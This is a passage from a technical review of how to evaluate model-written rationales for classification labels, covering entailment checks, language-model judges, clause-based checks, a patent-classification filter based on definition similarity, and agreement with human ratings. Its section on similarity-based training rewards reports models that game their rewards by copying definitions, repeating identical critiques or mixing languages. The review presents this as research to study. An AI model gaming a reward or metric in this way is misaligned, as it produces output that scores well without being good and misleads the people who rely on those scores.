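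To test a rationale against a definition, the evaluator turns the definition into a claim, "The post expresses intent to cause physical harm to a specific person or group", and asks whether the rationale implies it. B contradicts the claim, and a rationale that describes only a wish to cause harm does not imply it, because a wish is not an intention. To test for invented facts, the evaluator asks whether the post implies the rationale. For example, a post about breaking an arm does not imply that anyone will be shot. The copied definition passes both tests because it is true of the post, but it is a poor explanation because it gives no evidence.

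A strict model could also reject rationale A, because people can "hurt" each other's feelings and so A does not strictly imply physical harm. Giving the model the post along with the rationale would resolve the ambiguity, but the post might then supply conditions that are missing from the rationale.

Models trained to judge entailment are known to use shared words as a shortcut. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) recounts a 2019 experiment in which McCoy and colleagues tested such models, including BERT. In the test cases, as in Rationale B, two sentences shared most of their words but the first did not imply the second. The models predicted entailment anyway and scored below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing and 97% for expert annotators.

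The evidence on newer uses of entailment models is mixed. Michail and colleagues used one to discard edits that had not changed a sentence's meaning. When they inspected 200 of the remaining pairs in each of three datasets, 99–100% differed in meaning. However, the edits were designed to change the meaning, so most of them might have done so without the filter. In Frias's study, an entailment model detected broken instructions with an AUROC of 0.831 on one set of texts and 0.533 on another set from a separate writing session. The second set has only 40 rewrites, and its confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model might have been moderately useful or no use at all. An evaluator should at least test the model on rationales written by somebody else.

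Checking each rationale against its own definition and report would take a moderate amount of computation. Halterman and Keith's 30,000 news reports would require 60,000 runs of a fairly small model. Setting the threshold for "entailed" also requires some labelled examples. Pita warns that a person who labels them may respond to the same vocabulary as the model, in which case adjusting the threshold cannot remove the error they share.

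### Language-model judges

A language model can read the post, definition and rationale together and rate the rationale by written criteria. In principle, this can detect all five errors. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, built such a judge for models that decide whether text is harmful under a safety policy. They were concerned about models whose reasoning and decision do not match, such as a model that identifies a request as harmful in its rationale and then labels it safe.

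Their judge gives two separate scores. If $C$ is the policy, $X$ the text, $R$ the rationale and $Y$ the decision, then

$$S_{\text{pg}}=J_{\text{pg}}(C,X,R),\qquad S_{\text{de}}=J_{\text{de}}(R,Y),\qquad S_{\text{pec}}=\lambda S_{\text{pg}}+(1-\lambda)S_{\text{de}}$$

*Policy grounding*, $S_{\text{pg}}$, is high if the rationale identifies the relevant risk, cites or paraphrases the right rule and connects that rule to the text. Generic rationales score low, so this criterion covers rationales that copy the definition as well as those that invent a fact. *Decision entailment*, $S_{\text{de}}$, is a score from 1 to 10 for whether the decision follows from the rationale. A decision that contradicts the rationale gets 1 to 3 points. Rationale B with the label "threat" should therefore score very low, while the rationale about shooting could get full marks, because "threat" follows from it.

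It is useful to keep the grounding and entailment scores separate. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the judge gives the shooting rationale 2 for grounding and 10 for entailment, the combined score is 6. A rationale with 6 on both gets the same combined score, although only the shooting rationale contains an invention.

Wang and colleagues used the scores to choose training data. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, received the policy, a text and the correct decision, and wrote a rationale. The judge's scores determined which rationales a smaller model would learn from. They then repeated the training with each score removed from the filter. These are the average F1 scores of the 7-billion-parameter version on five benchmarks of harmful prompts and five of harmful responses:

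| Filter | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 81.58 | 81.65 |
| Without policy grounding | 79.90 | 80.09 |
| Without decision entailment | 80.88 | 80.98 |

Removing policy grounding lowered performance by about 1.6 points, and removing decision entailment lowered it by about 0.7. This fits the idea that checking a rationale against the policy and the text adds something that checking its consistency with the label does not. However, the differences are small, and they measure how useful the judge's scores are for selecting training data, which is only indirect evidence that the judge rates individual rationales correctly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may inherit the judge's biases and that more human validation would strengthen them.

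Judges can also mishandle negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that most of the models it tested were nearly perfect on affirmative prompts, but all of them did significantly worse on negated ones. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tested models that judge whether an image meets a written requirement. It asked each question in an affirmative and a negated form, so a consistent judge should always reverse its answer. Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 77.5% of the requirements and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for only 40.7%. These models judged images rather than rationales, but the result suggests phrasing questions affirmatively, as in "Does the rationale state that the writer intends harm?", and avoiding negated forms such as "Does the rationale not state...?"

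Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. Pita cites a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and estimated romantic attraction. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both treated negation as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction. A judge that resembles the labelling model could similarly approve a faulty rationale because the judge makes the same mistake as the model.

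A judge costs more to run than an entailment model, especially with a long policy. Checking 30,000 rationales against Meta's whole policy, one at a time, would require the judge to process about 790 million words. With a one-sentence definition, the cost would be modest.

### Checking each condition separately

A judge's single score does not show which condition of the definition failed. Pita proposes *grain calibration*, which means splitting a category into its conditions and asking about each one separately. He designed it for models that label texts, but it also works as a standard for rationales. He is concerned that a model can assign the right label because of words that merely tend to accompany the category. An ordinary prompt does not show which conditions the model applied, what evidence it found for each, or how it combined them.

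His main example is "care", one of the categories of moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. A text expresses care if it meets four conditions:

- It presents a sentient being as suffering.
- The author treats that suffering as morally relevant.
- The author takes a stance toward it.
- The case is distinct from fairness, loyalty or authority.

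Words such as "harm" and "suffering" do not satisfy any of these conditions by themselves. Pita turns the conditions into yes-or-no questions, which he calls clauses, and the model has to quote the text that justifies each answer. The three clauses in his worked version are whether the text refers to suffering or vulnerability, whether a sentient being's welfare is at stake (and not just a negative feeling), and whether the writer evaluates the suffering.

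Here are three invented texts:

- **Dogs:** "They left the dogs chained in the heat without water, and nobody should forgive them."
- **Patient:** "The patient fractured her wrist and reported severe pain."
- **Nurses:** "The nurses cannot feed their children while the managers take bonuses, and it is a disgrace."

| Clause | Dogs | Patient | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering or vulnerability | Yes: "without water" | Yes: "severe pain" | Yes: "cannot feed their children" |
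| Welfare at stake | Yes: "chained in the heat" | Yes: "fractured her wrist" | Yes: "their children" |
| Evaluation | Yes: "nobody should forgive them" | No | Yes: "it is a disgrace" |

The text about the dogs expresses care. The medical note does not, because it reports an injury without evaluating it. The text about the nurses is harder to classify, because it passes all three clauses but its main complaint is about unequal treatment, which belongs under fairness. The fourth condition was meant to deal with such cases, but none of the three clauses tests for it. A working version would probably need another clause and a decision on whether one text can express both care and fairness.

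The last step combines the answers by a stated rule. For a category that is either present or absent, Pita suggests logistic regression, fitted to labels that people have assigned:

$$P(\text{care})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+b_3x_3)}}$$

Each $x$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the weights $b$ come from the fit. With made-up values of $b_0=-5$ and 2 for each other weight, three yeses give a probability of 0.73 and two give 0.27, so the medical note is not labelled as care. Suppose the fit instead gave $b_0=-3$, $b_1=6$ and zero for the other two clauses. The medical note would then have a probability of 0.95, and the researcher could see from the weights that only the mention of suffering counts. The researcher would revise the clauses and fit the rule again until the weights made sense under the theory. If two clauses nearly always get the same answer, as the first two do in this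 small table, the split may be in the wrong place.

Nobody has yet shown that the full method works. Pita's paper contains no original data, and he says that a forthcoming paper will demonstrate the method on moral foundations. The related evidence he cites is mixed. In the speed-dating study, breaking the task into parts roughly doubled the variance that the model's predictions explained. But splitting a category into clauses does not help if each clause becomes a keyword search. When Hou and colleagues split the labelling of students' comments into steps, some of their prompts had the model look for words such as "think" and "believe", and giving the model the text that the students were discussing lowered its accuracy.

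For the threat example, the clauses would be that the writer states an intention ("I will"), that it involves physical harm ("break your arm") and that it has a specific target ("you"). The definition requires all three, so the rule can be that the answer for every clause must be yes, which needs no fitting. A rationale that has to quote the post for each clause cannot merely copy the definition. If it quotes a mention of a gun that is not in the post, an ordinary text search will reveal the error.

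A rationale can quote a text accurately and still misrepresent it. The post "I would never tell anyone 'I will break your arm'" contains every phrase needed to pass, and only the words outside the quoted phrases reverse its meaning. Someone also has to write and test the clauses, and three for each of the 142 classes in Halterman and Keith's largest codebook would make 426. Asking three separate questions about each of 30,000 texts would take 90,000 model calls. A sensible way to reduce this work is to run the clauses only on labels where a mistake would be serious, or on rationales that an entailment model or judge has already flagged.

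## A patent classifier that filters rationales by similarity to class definitions

Definition similarity takes much less computation per rationale than a language-model judge, so it is attractive when there are millions of rationales to sort. Yoo and colleagues, who supplied the antenna example, use it in their method, Self-Filtered Distillation (2025, revised 2026), to decide which patents a small model should learn from. They call definition similarity Class Entailment Alignment (CEA), but it is an ordinary cosine similarity and does not test for entailment.

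### How the filter works

The data come from USPTO-2M, a collection of more than two million US patents. Each patent has one or more of 637 subclasses of the Cooperative Patent Classification as labels. A "teacher" model, Qwen3-30B, takes the patent text and outputs subclasses with a justification of fewer than 60 words. Each patent then gets three scores.

*Self-consistency* (SC) measures whether the teacher explains itself the same way each time. In the experiments, the teacher answers the same prompt three times, and SC is the average of the three cosines between the resulting rationales $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$:

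$$SC=\frac{\cos(\phi(r_1),\phi(r_2))+\cos(\phi(r_1),\phi(r_3))+\cos(\phi(r_2),\phi(r_3))}{3}$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. CEA uses the same encoder to compare a rationale $r$ with the definition $d_y$ of every subclass $y$ in the teacher's predicted set $\hat Y$, and averages the results:

$$CEA=\frac{1}{|\hat Y|}\sum_{y\in\hat Y}\cos(\phi(r),\phi(d_y))$$

For the third score, a judge model, Qwen3-32B, reads the patent, the labels and the rationale and gives a rating from 1 to 5. A sigmoid function, $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1.

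The trust score $T$ is the plain average of the three. It enters the training loss of the "student", Qwen3-0.6B, as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\{T(x)\ge\tau\}\cdot T(x)\cdot \mathrm{Loss}(f(x),y)$$

The loss excludes patents whose rationales score below the threshold $\tau$ and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. It compares the student's predicted labels $f(x)$ with the correct labels $y$, so by this formula the student never learns to write rationales.

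Suppose the cosines between a patent's three rationales are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, which gives an SC of 0.85. The rationale has a cosine of 0.65 with the definition, and the judge gives it the top rating of 5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.993. The average of the three scores is 0.83, below the threshold of 0.9 that Yoo and colleagues chose, so the student would not be trained on this patent.

### What the experiments found

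Filtering with a threshold of 0.9 raised the student's Micro-F1 from 0.821 to 0.960, but its Macro-F1 hardly changed, from 0.401 to 0.404. Micro-F1 pools all the label decisions, so common subclasses dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the subclasses' separate F1 scores, so a rare subclass counts as much as a common one. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 gave a better Macro-F1 (0.462) and a worse Micro-F1 (0.890), which suggests that the stricter filter removed examples the student needed for rare subclasses.

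The 2026 revision also reports a gain in Macro-F1 of up to 38.7%. That figure compares a 3-billion-parameter student with a 0.6-billion-parameter baseline, so it combines the effect of the filter with that of a model five times as large. Between students of the same size, Macro-F1 rises from 0.401 to 0.404, a gain of less than 1%.

Most of the gain in Micro-F1 also disappears against a stronger baseline, ordinary distillation on the teacher's rationales, which reached 0.942 without trust scores. The "no filtering" model is supposed to weight each patent by its trust score, but it has the same Micro-F1 and Macro-F1 as the baseline trained only on labels. Either the weighting made no difference to three decimal places, or the two rows report the same run.

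Yoo and colleagues then tried each score alone and each pair of scores, always with a threshold of 0.9. Subset accuracy is the share of patents for which the student got the whole set of labels right. The last column shows the correlation between the score and people's ratings of 1,000 rationales.

| Scores used | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Subset accuracy | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
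| SC | 0.932 | 0.354 | 0.898 | 0.623 |
| CEA | 0.952 | 0.367 | 0.922 | 0.612 |
| Judge | 0.893 | 0.355 | 0.844 | 0.528 |
| SC and CEA | 0.922 | 0.346 | 0.859 | 0.584 |
| CEA and judge | 0.957 | 0.359 | 0.930 | 0.631 |
| SC and judge (no CEA) | 0.797 | 0.262 | 0.695 | 0.475 |
| All three | 0.960 | 0.404 | 0.930 | 0.685 |

CEA performed best of the three scores when used alone, and removing it lowered performance the most. Yoo and colleagues conclude that it plays the central role. But the result without CEA is odd, because averaging SC and the judge score gave 0.797, which is worse than not filtering, while SC alone reached 0.932 and the judge alone 0.893.

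The fixed threshold may explain this. If the sigmoid takes the judge's rating directly, as the formula implies, a rating of 1 becomes 0.731, a 3 becomes 0.953 and a 5 becomes 0.993. The judge's score is therefore above 0.9 for any rationale rated at least partly correct. Averaging this score with SC makes the filter more lenient. SC alone has to exceed 0.9 to pass, but with a judge's rating of 3 or more it only has to exceed about 0.81 to 0.85. Dropping CEA may therefore have let most of the patents through, so a result near the unfiltered 0.821 would be unsurprising.

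A fairer ablation would adjust each threshold so that every filter kept the same number of patents. Yoo and colleagues do not report how many passed, and the number can matter a good deal. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) used rationales from 11 teachers and found that the quality of the students followed the number of rationales that passed the filter and had little to do with the percentage. A control trained on labels alone, but on more data, beat the best student by about 9 points.

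### Which rationales pass

For the average to exceed 0.9, the three scores must total more than 2.7. SC and the judge's score are each at most 1, so CEA must be above 0.7. If SC is 0.90 and the judge's rating is 4 (a score of 0.982), CEA must be above 0.818.

The patent filter's minimum cosine of 0.7 is high for this encoder. Even the true paraphrases in Herbold's dataset averaged only 0.83. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), a paper on recognising emotions, uses the same encoder in a training reward and gives the maximum score for any cosine of at least 0.7.

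A 60-word rationale about the details of an invention will usually differ somewhat from a one-sentence definition of a whole technical field. The filter therefore probably favours rationales that stay close to the definition, and patents that are typical of their subclass. Typical patents may well be useful for training, but then the filter works by selecting easy examples rather than by detecting sound reasoning.

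It also works against patents with several labels, because one vector cannot be close to several different definitions at once. If the definitions of $k$ labels all have a cosine of $c$ with each other, the highest possible CEA is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}}$$

With $c=0.3$, for example, the limit is 0.81 for two labels, 0.73 for three and 0.69 for four. A patent with four such labels could never pass, however good its rationale. Taking the highest cosine instead of the average would avoid this, but a rationale could then pass by matching only one of the four labels. Separate rationales for each label, as suggested earlier, would avoid both problems.

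The judge has little influence on which patents pass. Its instructions define a 3 as reasoning with logical gaps or weak support, and a 5 as perfectly logical reasoning. The difference between these scores accounts for only 0.04 of the required 2.7, so a slightly higher cosine similarity can make up for it.

### Circular comparisons

The prompt for generating CEA's definitions gives a language model only the subclass code, without the official wording, and asks for a "concise, official definition" in one sentence. The result therefore depends on what the model learned about the code in training. If the model defines a rare subclass incorrectly, CEA compares the rationale with the wrong definition.

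The more serious problem is that the explanation and the definition may contain the same error. In one of Yoo and colleagues' examples, a model misclassifies an artificial-intelligence patent (G06N) as general data processing (G06F). Suppose a model wrongly associates G06F with neural networks, so it assigns the patent to G06F and explains that the invention trains a neural network. If the same model, or one trained on similar data, also wrote the definition of G06F, the definition would mention neural networks too. CEA would be high because both texts contain the same mistake. Using the official definitions, which are public, would avoid this problem and take little extra work.

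The teacher's instructions add to the circularity. The prompt tells the teacher twice to align its reasoning with the subclass definitions, and the sample rationale, about a wrench, ends with a statement that the features align with subclass B25B. A high CEA therefore partly measures how well the teacher followed that instruction. The score still has some use, because a teacher that cannot connect a patent to its label should find the instruction harder to follow, but a capable model can write a definition-like sentence for almost any label.

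The human ratings are not independent of CEA either. Three annotators rated each rationale from 1 to 5 for logical consistency, plausibility and "task alignment", and the final rating is the average. Task alignment means how well the rationale fits the definitions of the predicted codes, which is what CEA is supposed to measure. Under the rating guidelines, a rationale for H04L that discusses only antennas gets a 2 for task alignment, and the description of CEA uses the same example of a low score. Some of the correlation of 0.612 must come from this shared criterion. Separate correlations for logical consistency and plausibility would show how much correlation remains without it.

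SC, which uses simple repetition and no definitions, correlated slightly better with the annotators' judgment (0.623) than CEA did. If CEA measures anything beyond the general quality of the rationale, that did not give it an advantage over SC here.

### Correlations that cannot be right

Yoo and colleagues also cite the correlation of 0.475 without CEA as evidence of its importance. That number is impossible if they averaged the scores as described and used the same 1,000 rationales throughout. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two scores with standard deviations $s_X$ and $s_Y$, and let $r_X$ and $r_Y$ be their correlations with the human ratings $H$, both positive. The standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations, so

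$$\mathrm{corr}(X+Y,H)=\frac{s_Xr_X+s_Yr_Y}{s_{X+Y}}\ \ge\ \frac{s_Xr_X+s_Yr_Y}{s_X+s_Y}\ \ge\ \min(r_X,r_Y)$$

An average of two scores therefore correlates with the ratings at least as well as the worse of the two. SC has 0.623 and the judge 0.528, so together they cannot fall below 0.528. The reported value is 0.475. SC and CEA together cannot fall below 0.612, and the reported value is 0.584. (Rank correlations can break this rule, but the paper reports Pearson correlations.)

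A different sample for some rows might explain the contradiction. The annotation procedure also differs between versions of the paper. Each annotator rated 500 rationales in the 2025 version and all 1,000 in the revision, yet Krippendorff's alpha is 0.641 in both. Until someone resolves this, the fall from 0.685 to 0.475 should not count as evidence for CEA. The contradiction does not affect the correlations for single scores.

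### The missing controls

Yoo and colleagues argue that their scores detect unreliable rationales that BLEU and ROUGE would miss, but they do not test an overlap score. An easy comparison would be to replace CEA with the ROUGE-1 score between rationale and definition. The two scores might select many of the same patents, because the teacher was told to follow the definitions.

Swapping the definitions would test whether their content matters. An evaluator would score each rationale against the definition of a randomly chosen subclass, keep the same number of patents as before and train the student again. If the student did nearly as well, the benefit would have come from some general property of the rationales, such as brevity or a formal style. A harder test would use the definition of the most similar subclass, such as G06F for a G06N patent. If the student did worse with that definition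 than with the correct one, this would show that CEA can separate neighbouring categories.

The simplest control is a random sample of patents that matches the filtered set in size and in its mix of subclasses and label counts. It would show whether the filter does anything besides change the composition of the training data. None of these controls requires new human ratings.

### From filter to training reward

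Any filter selects partly for the errors in its score. If CEA and the human ratings are linearly related with a correlation of 0.612, rationales whose CEA is two standard deviations above average will have human ratings about 1.2 standard deviations above average. The rest of their advantage in CEA comes from things the annotators did not value.

A filter can at least choose only among rationales that already exist. When the score becomes a training reward, the model can learn to write new texts that exploit its errors. Most of the recent experiments use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer $y_i$ gets a reward $r_i$. As *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) sets out, the training signal for an answer is its advantage over the group:

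$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

Dividing by $s_r$ discards how far apart the cosines are. Three rationales with cosines of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 have advantages of -1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do three with cosines of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. If similarity is the only reward, a difference of 0.01 that reflects only phrasing can affect training as much as a real difference in content.

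Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DP-RFT*, used a related training method to measure what happens when a model optimises similarity too far. They trained a model to write synthetic medical abstracts and rewarded it for their average embedding similarity to a set of real ones. They set the reward to zero if the text did not follow its prompt. To judge the synthetic abstracts, they trained GPT-2 on them and tested how well it predicted the next token in real abstracts.

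| | Mean similarity to real abstracts | GPT-2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.44 | 33.04 |
| Similarity reward with prompt check | 0.47 | 38.31 |
| Similarity reward alone | 0.56 | 36.85 |
| Real abstracts | 0.54 | 40.33 |

When similarity was the only reward, the synthetic abstracts became more similar to the real ones than the real ones were to each other. They were more useful for training than abstracts from the untrained model, but less useful than those written under both rewards. A mean similarity above that of genuine examples is a warning sign, and evaluators can check for it in rationales too. If a model's rationales are closer to the definitions than good human rationales are, the model has probably learned to imitate the definitions.

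Models also find other shortcuts. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned rewards when its critiques of an answer resembled human critiques. Under a recall-based reward, it wrote far too many critiques, since each extra one might match something. Under an F1-based reward, it eventually repeated identical critiques, and its reward rose while its verdicts got worse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a multilingual encoder to reward translations between Tibetan and Chinese. The encoder gave high scores to text that mixed the two languages, so the model often mixed them until the researchers added a rule that checked the script.

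Overlap rewards have the same weakness. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained a model with BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR (another overlap score) as rewards, one at a time. Each reward gave the best result on its own metric, but usually worse results on the others. A higher score on the metric used as the reward is therefore weak evidence of better text. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) added penalties for copying the source sentence and for exceeding the reference by more than five words. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) rewarded medical reasoning for its Jaccard similarity to a reference and needed a penalty for repetition. The paper acknowledges that this reward encourages the right clinical terms but doesn't check whether the reasoning connects them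 validly.

### Why some similarity rewards work

Similarity rewards can also succeed. The closest case to rationales is a tutoring model for the Italian medical-school entrance exam, which Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, rewarded for explanations that resembled a human tutor's explanation of the same question. Their reward subtracts a baseline:

$$R=4\left[\cos(v_{\mathrm{gen}},v_{\mathrm{tutor}})-\cos(v_{\mathrm{gen}},v_{\mathrm{avg}})\right]$$

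Here $v_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the average embedding of randomly chosen explanations. This baseline depends on the generated text, so it penalises explanations that resemble the average one. Subtracting a fixed number would have no effect in GRPO, because the group's mean would fall by the same amount. The model also received rewards for the correct answer, the right format and writing out its thinking.

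Three language-model judges compared the resulting explanations on logic, mathematics and physics questions. The embedding reward had an Elo rating of 1554, against 1507 for a ROUGE-L reward and 1467 for the original model. Its 47-point lead over ROUGE-L is modest, equivalent to winning about 57% of comparisons. Accuracy was nearly the same (0.581 and 0.580). Pappone and colleagues describe the explanations as more faithful, but they did not test whether the explanations reflect how the model reached its answers. They also acknowledge that a model could still game the reward.

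Even BLEU can be a useful reward for training. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used it to train models to follow instructions. The average score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 it reached with a reward model trained on human preferences. Random rewards gave only 35.3. In a separate test on pairs of chatbot answers, BLEU scores matched people's preferences more than 72% of the time when a strong model had written the single reference, but only 60.9% when a weak model had. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched them 65.1% of the time.

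In both of these successes, the reference was a good answer to the particular question, so a model that learned to reproduce it perfectly would have learned to answer well. With definition similarity, the definition itself earns the maximum cosine of 1. The better a model optimises that reward, the less information about the item its rationales need to contain, and the copied definitions described earlier become the ideal output. Pappone and colleagues' baseline would not prevent this, since a definition can be far from the average explanation and still be the same for every item in its class.

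A developer who wants to use definition similarity in training would also need a condition that repeating the definition cannot satisfy. Xu and colleagues' design suggests giving no reward unless a judge confirms that the rationale cites evidence and that the evidence is in the post. Definition similarity would count only after that check. Capping the similarity score at the level of good human rationales would remove the incentive to imitate the definition further. The developer should then evaluate the result with a measure not used in training, preferably ratings from people who have read the posts.

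## How well the scores agree with human ratings

Researchers test whether a score tracks the quality of rationales by asking people to rate a sample of them and correlating the ratings with the scores. Nearly all of these studies compare each rationale with a reference explanation of the same item rather than a label definition, so they provide only indirect evidence about scores based on label definitions.

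### Items and systems

An evaluator who wants to find bad rationales can check how well the scores correlate with human ratings across individual rationales. Someone choosing between models can instead average the scores and ratings for each system and correlate those averages.

Per-system correlations tend to be higher because averaging cancels out noise. Suppose that real differences between systems make up a share $b$ of the variance in both the scores and the ratings, and that the rest is unrelated noise. The per-item correlation is then $b$. With $n$ rationales per system, the correlation between the averages is about

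$$\frac{b}{b+(1-b)/n}$$

If $b$ is 0.1 and each system wrote 100 rationales, the per-item correlation is 0.1 and the per-system correlation is 0.92, so the same score could be nearly useless for judging one rationale and very good for ranking systems.

Averages can even hide a relationship that runs the other way. Here are three invented systems with two rationales each:

| System | Ratings | Cosines | Mean rating | Mean cosine |
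|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | 0.65 and 0.45 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | 0.70 and 0.50 | 4 | 0.60 |

The systems' mean cosine similarities and mean human ratings have a correlation of 1. But within every system, the rationale with the higher human rating has the lower cosine similarity, and across all six rationales the correlation is -0.48.

Per-system studies also tend to have very few data points. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared five models and found correlations of 0.63 and 0.67 between a model judge's coherence score and two human ratings, but neither was statistically significant. With five models and no ties, the judge's score and a human rating would have to rank the models identically for their correlation to be significant at the usual 5% level.

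### Early comparisons

*e-ViL* (2021) collected ratings for 3,566 explanations in what was then the largest study of this kind. Four models answered questions about images and explained their answers. Crowdworkers answered each question themselves, then rated whether the explanation justified the model's answer as "no" (0), "weak no" (1/3), "weak yes" (2/3) or "yes" (1). *e-ViL* discarded a worker's rating if they had answered that question wrong. The table shows the per-item rank correlations between these ratings and five of the ten scores tested. METEOR is an overlap score that also matches word stems and synonyms, and BLEURT is a model trained to predict human judgments of a text from a reference.

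| Score | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |

BERTScore had the best overall correlation with human ratings, at 0.293. If scores and ratings are roughly normally distributed, the higher-rated of two random explanations also gets the higher BERTScore about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

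Agreement with human ratings depended more on the dataset than on the choice of score. VQA-X has simple questions about photographs, and its explanations are short and predictable. VCR asks about scenes from films, and its explanations are often speculative, so many different ones can be right. BLEU and ROUGE-L had no significant correlation with the human ratings on VCR. *e-ViL* gives the example of a girl who looks happy. One explanation could mention her smile and another the goal her team has just scored. Both would be correct, but they have little in common in wording or meaning, so comparing embeddings doesn't solve the problem.

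*A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) found that BERTScore and BLEURT correlated better than BLEU and ROUGE with people's ratings of explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain events influence each other. *Chain of Explanation* (2022), which is closer to content moderation, found something similar for explanations of why a post is implicitly hateful. BLEURT's correlation with people's ratings was 0.50 for informativeness and 0.41 for clarity, compared with 0.34 and 0.26 for BERTScore.

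Agreement also depends on what the raters are asked to judge. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), both BLEU and BERTScore agreed well with people's votes on grammar, but clearly disagreed with their votes on whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. An overall "quality" rating could therefore make a score look like a better measure of the reasoning than it is.

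Comparisons between systems from this period were not reassuring either. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers rate explanations from seven models, along with the human-written reference explanations. The models' BLEU scores differed by up to 10.17 points out of 100, but explanations from the model with the highest score were not rated significantly more correct than those from the model with the lowest. However, the two significant differences between models both favoured the one with the higher BLEU score.

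The reference explanations ranked in the lower half on all four of Schuff and colleagues' questions, although they did not differ significantly from the models' explanations. If people don't prefer the references, there is little reason to expect them to prefer the explanations that most resemble the references.

### When overlap works

Overlap scores can agree much more closely with human ratings when the format leaves little choice of wording. *GLUCOSE* (Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues, 2020) collected explanations of events in children's stories and reported a correlation of 0.891 between BLEU and human ratings. Workers wrote the explanations by filling in slots for a subject, verb and object on either side of a fixed connective. For a story in which a boy called Gage turns his bike sharply after a car turns in front of him, one explanation was "Gage wants safety" *causes or enables*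 "Gage turned his bike". For explanations of motives, workers could choose only the verbs "feel", "want" and "like".

Mostafazadeh and colleagues chose this format after pilot studies because they concluded that people who wrote freely would not reach enough consensus. In this format, two workers who agree about Gage's motive will probably write nearly the same words, so a difference in wording usually reflects a difference in content. BLEU requires this correspondence between wording and content, which ordinary rationales lack.

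A moderation team could create this condition by requiring every rationale to have the form "The writer intends to [action] [target]". Overlap with a reference explanation in the same form would then be informative, especially if the evaluator compared only the words filled in for the action and target. Overlap with the definition would not become much more informative, because the definition contains no specific action or target.

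Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, provide more recent evidence from a task that has a lot in common with explaining a label. In German law exams, students identify a rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and draw a conclusion. Three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions without knowing whether a person, a model or both had written it. These are the correlations between the average grade and each score against an expert's solution:

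| Score | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.72 |
| BLEU | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.68 |
| Cosine similarity (Sentence-BERT) | 0.32 |

A model judge with a detailed grading rubric reached 0.76, only slightly more than METEOR.

Disagreement among the reviewers cannot explain the low correlation for cosine similarity. The averaged grades had a reliability of 0.84, so a perfect measure of quality could correlate with them at about √0.84, or 0.92. The small sample of 45 solutions is a bigger concern because it makes the 95% confidence intervals wide, at roughly 0.03 to 0.56 for cosine similarity and 0.51 to 0.82 for BLEU.

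Nagl and colleagues attribute the success of overlap to the rigid style of these exams, in which good solutions share legal citations and standard phrases. Embeddings may also have done worse because the encoder read only the beginning of each solution, since many were over a thousand words long. But overlap also beat embeddings on short questions with answers of about 50 to 170 words, graded by a model judge, so truncation is unlikely to be the full explanation.

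Length probably explains part of BLEU's agreement with human ratings. On a larger set of 581 published exam cases, ranking the twelve models by average solution length gives the same order as ranking them by BLEU, except for one swapped pair of neighbours. The model with the shortest solutions averaged about 700 words and had a BLEU of 0.004, while the model with the longest averaged about 2,800 words and had a BLEU of 0.081. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got the best grades from the judge, was only sixth by BLEU. In the human-graded sample, controlling for length weakened the correlations between overlap scores and human grades but did not remove them.

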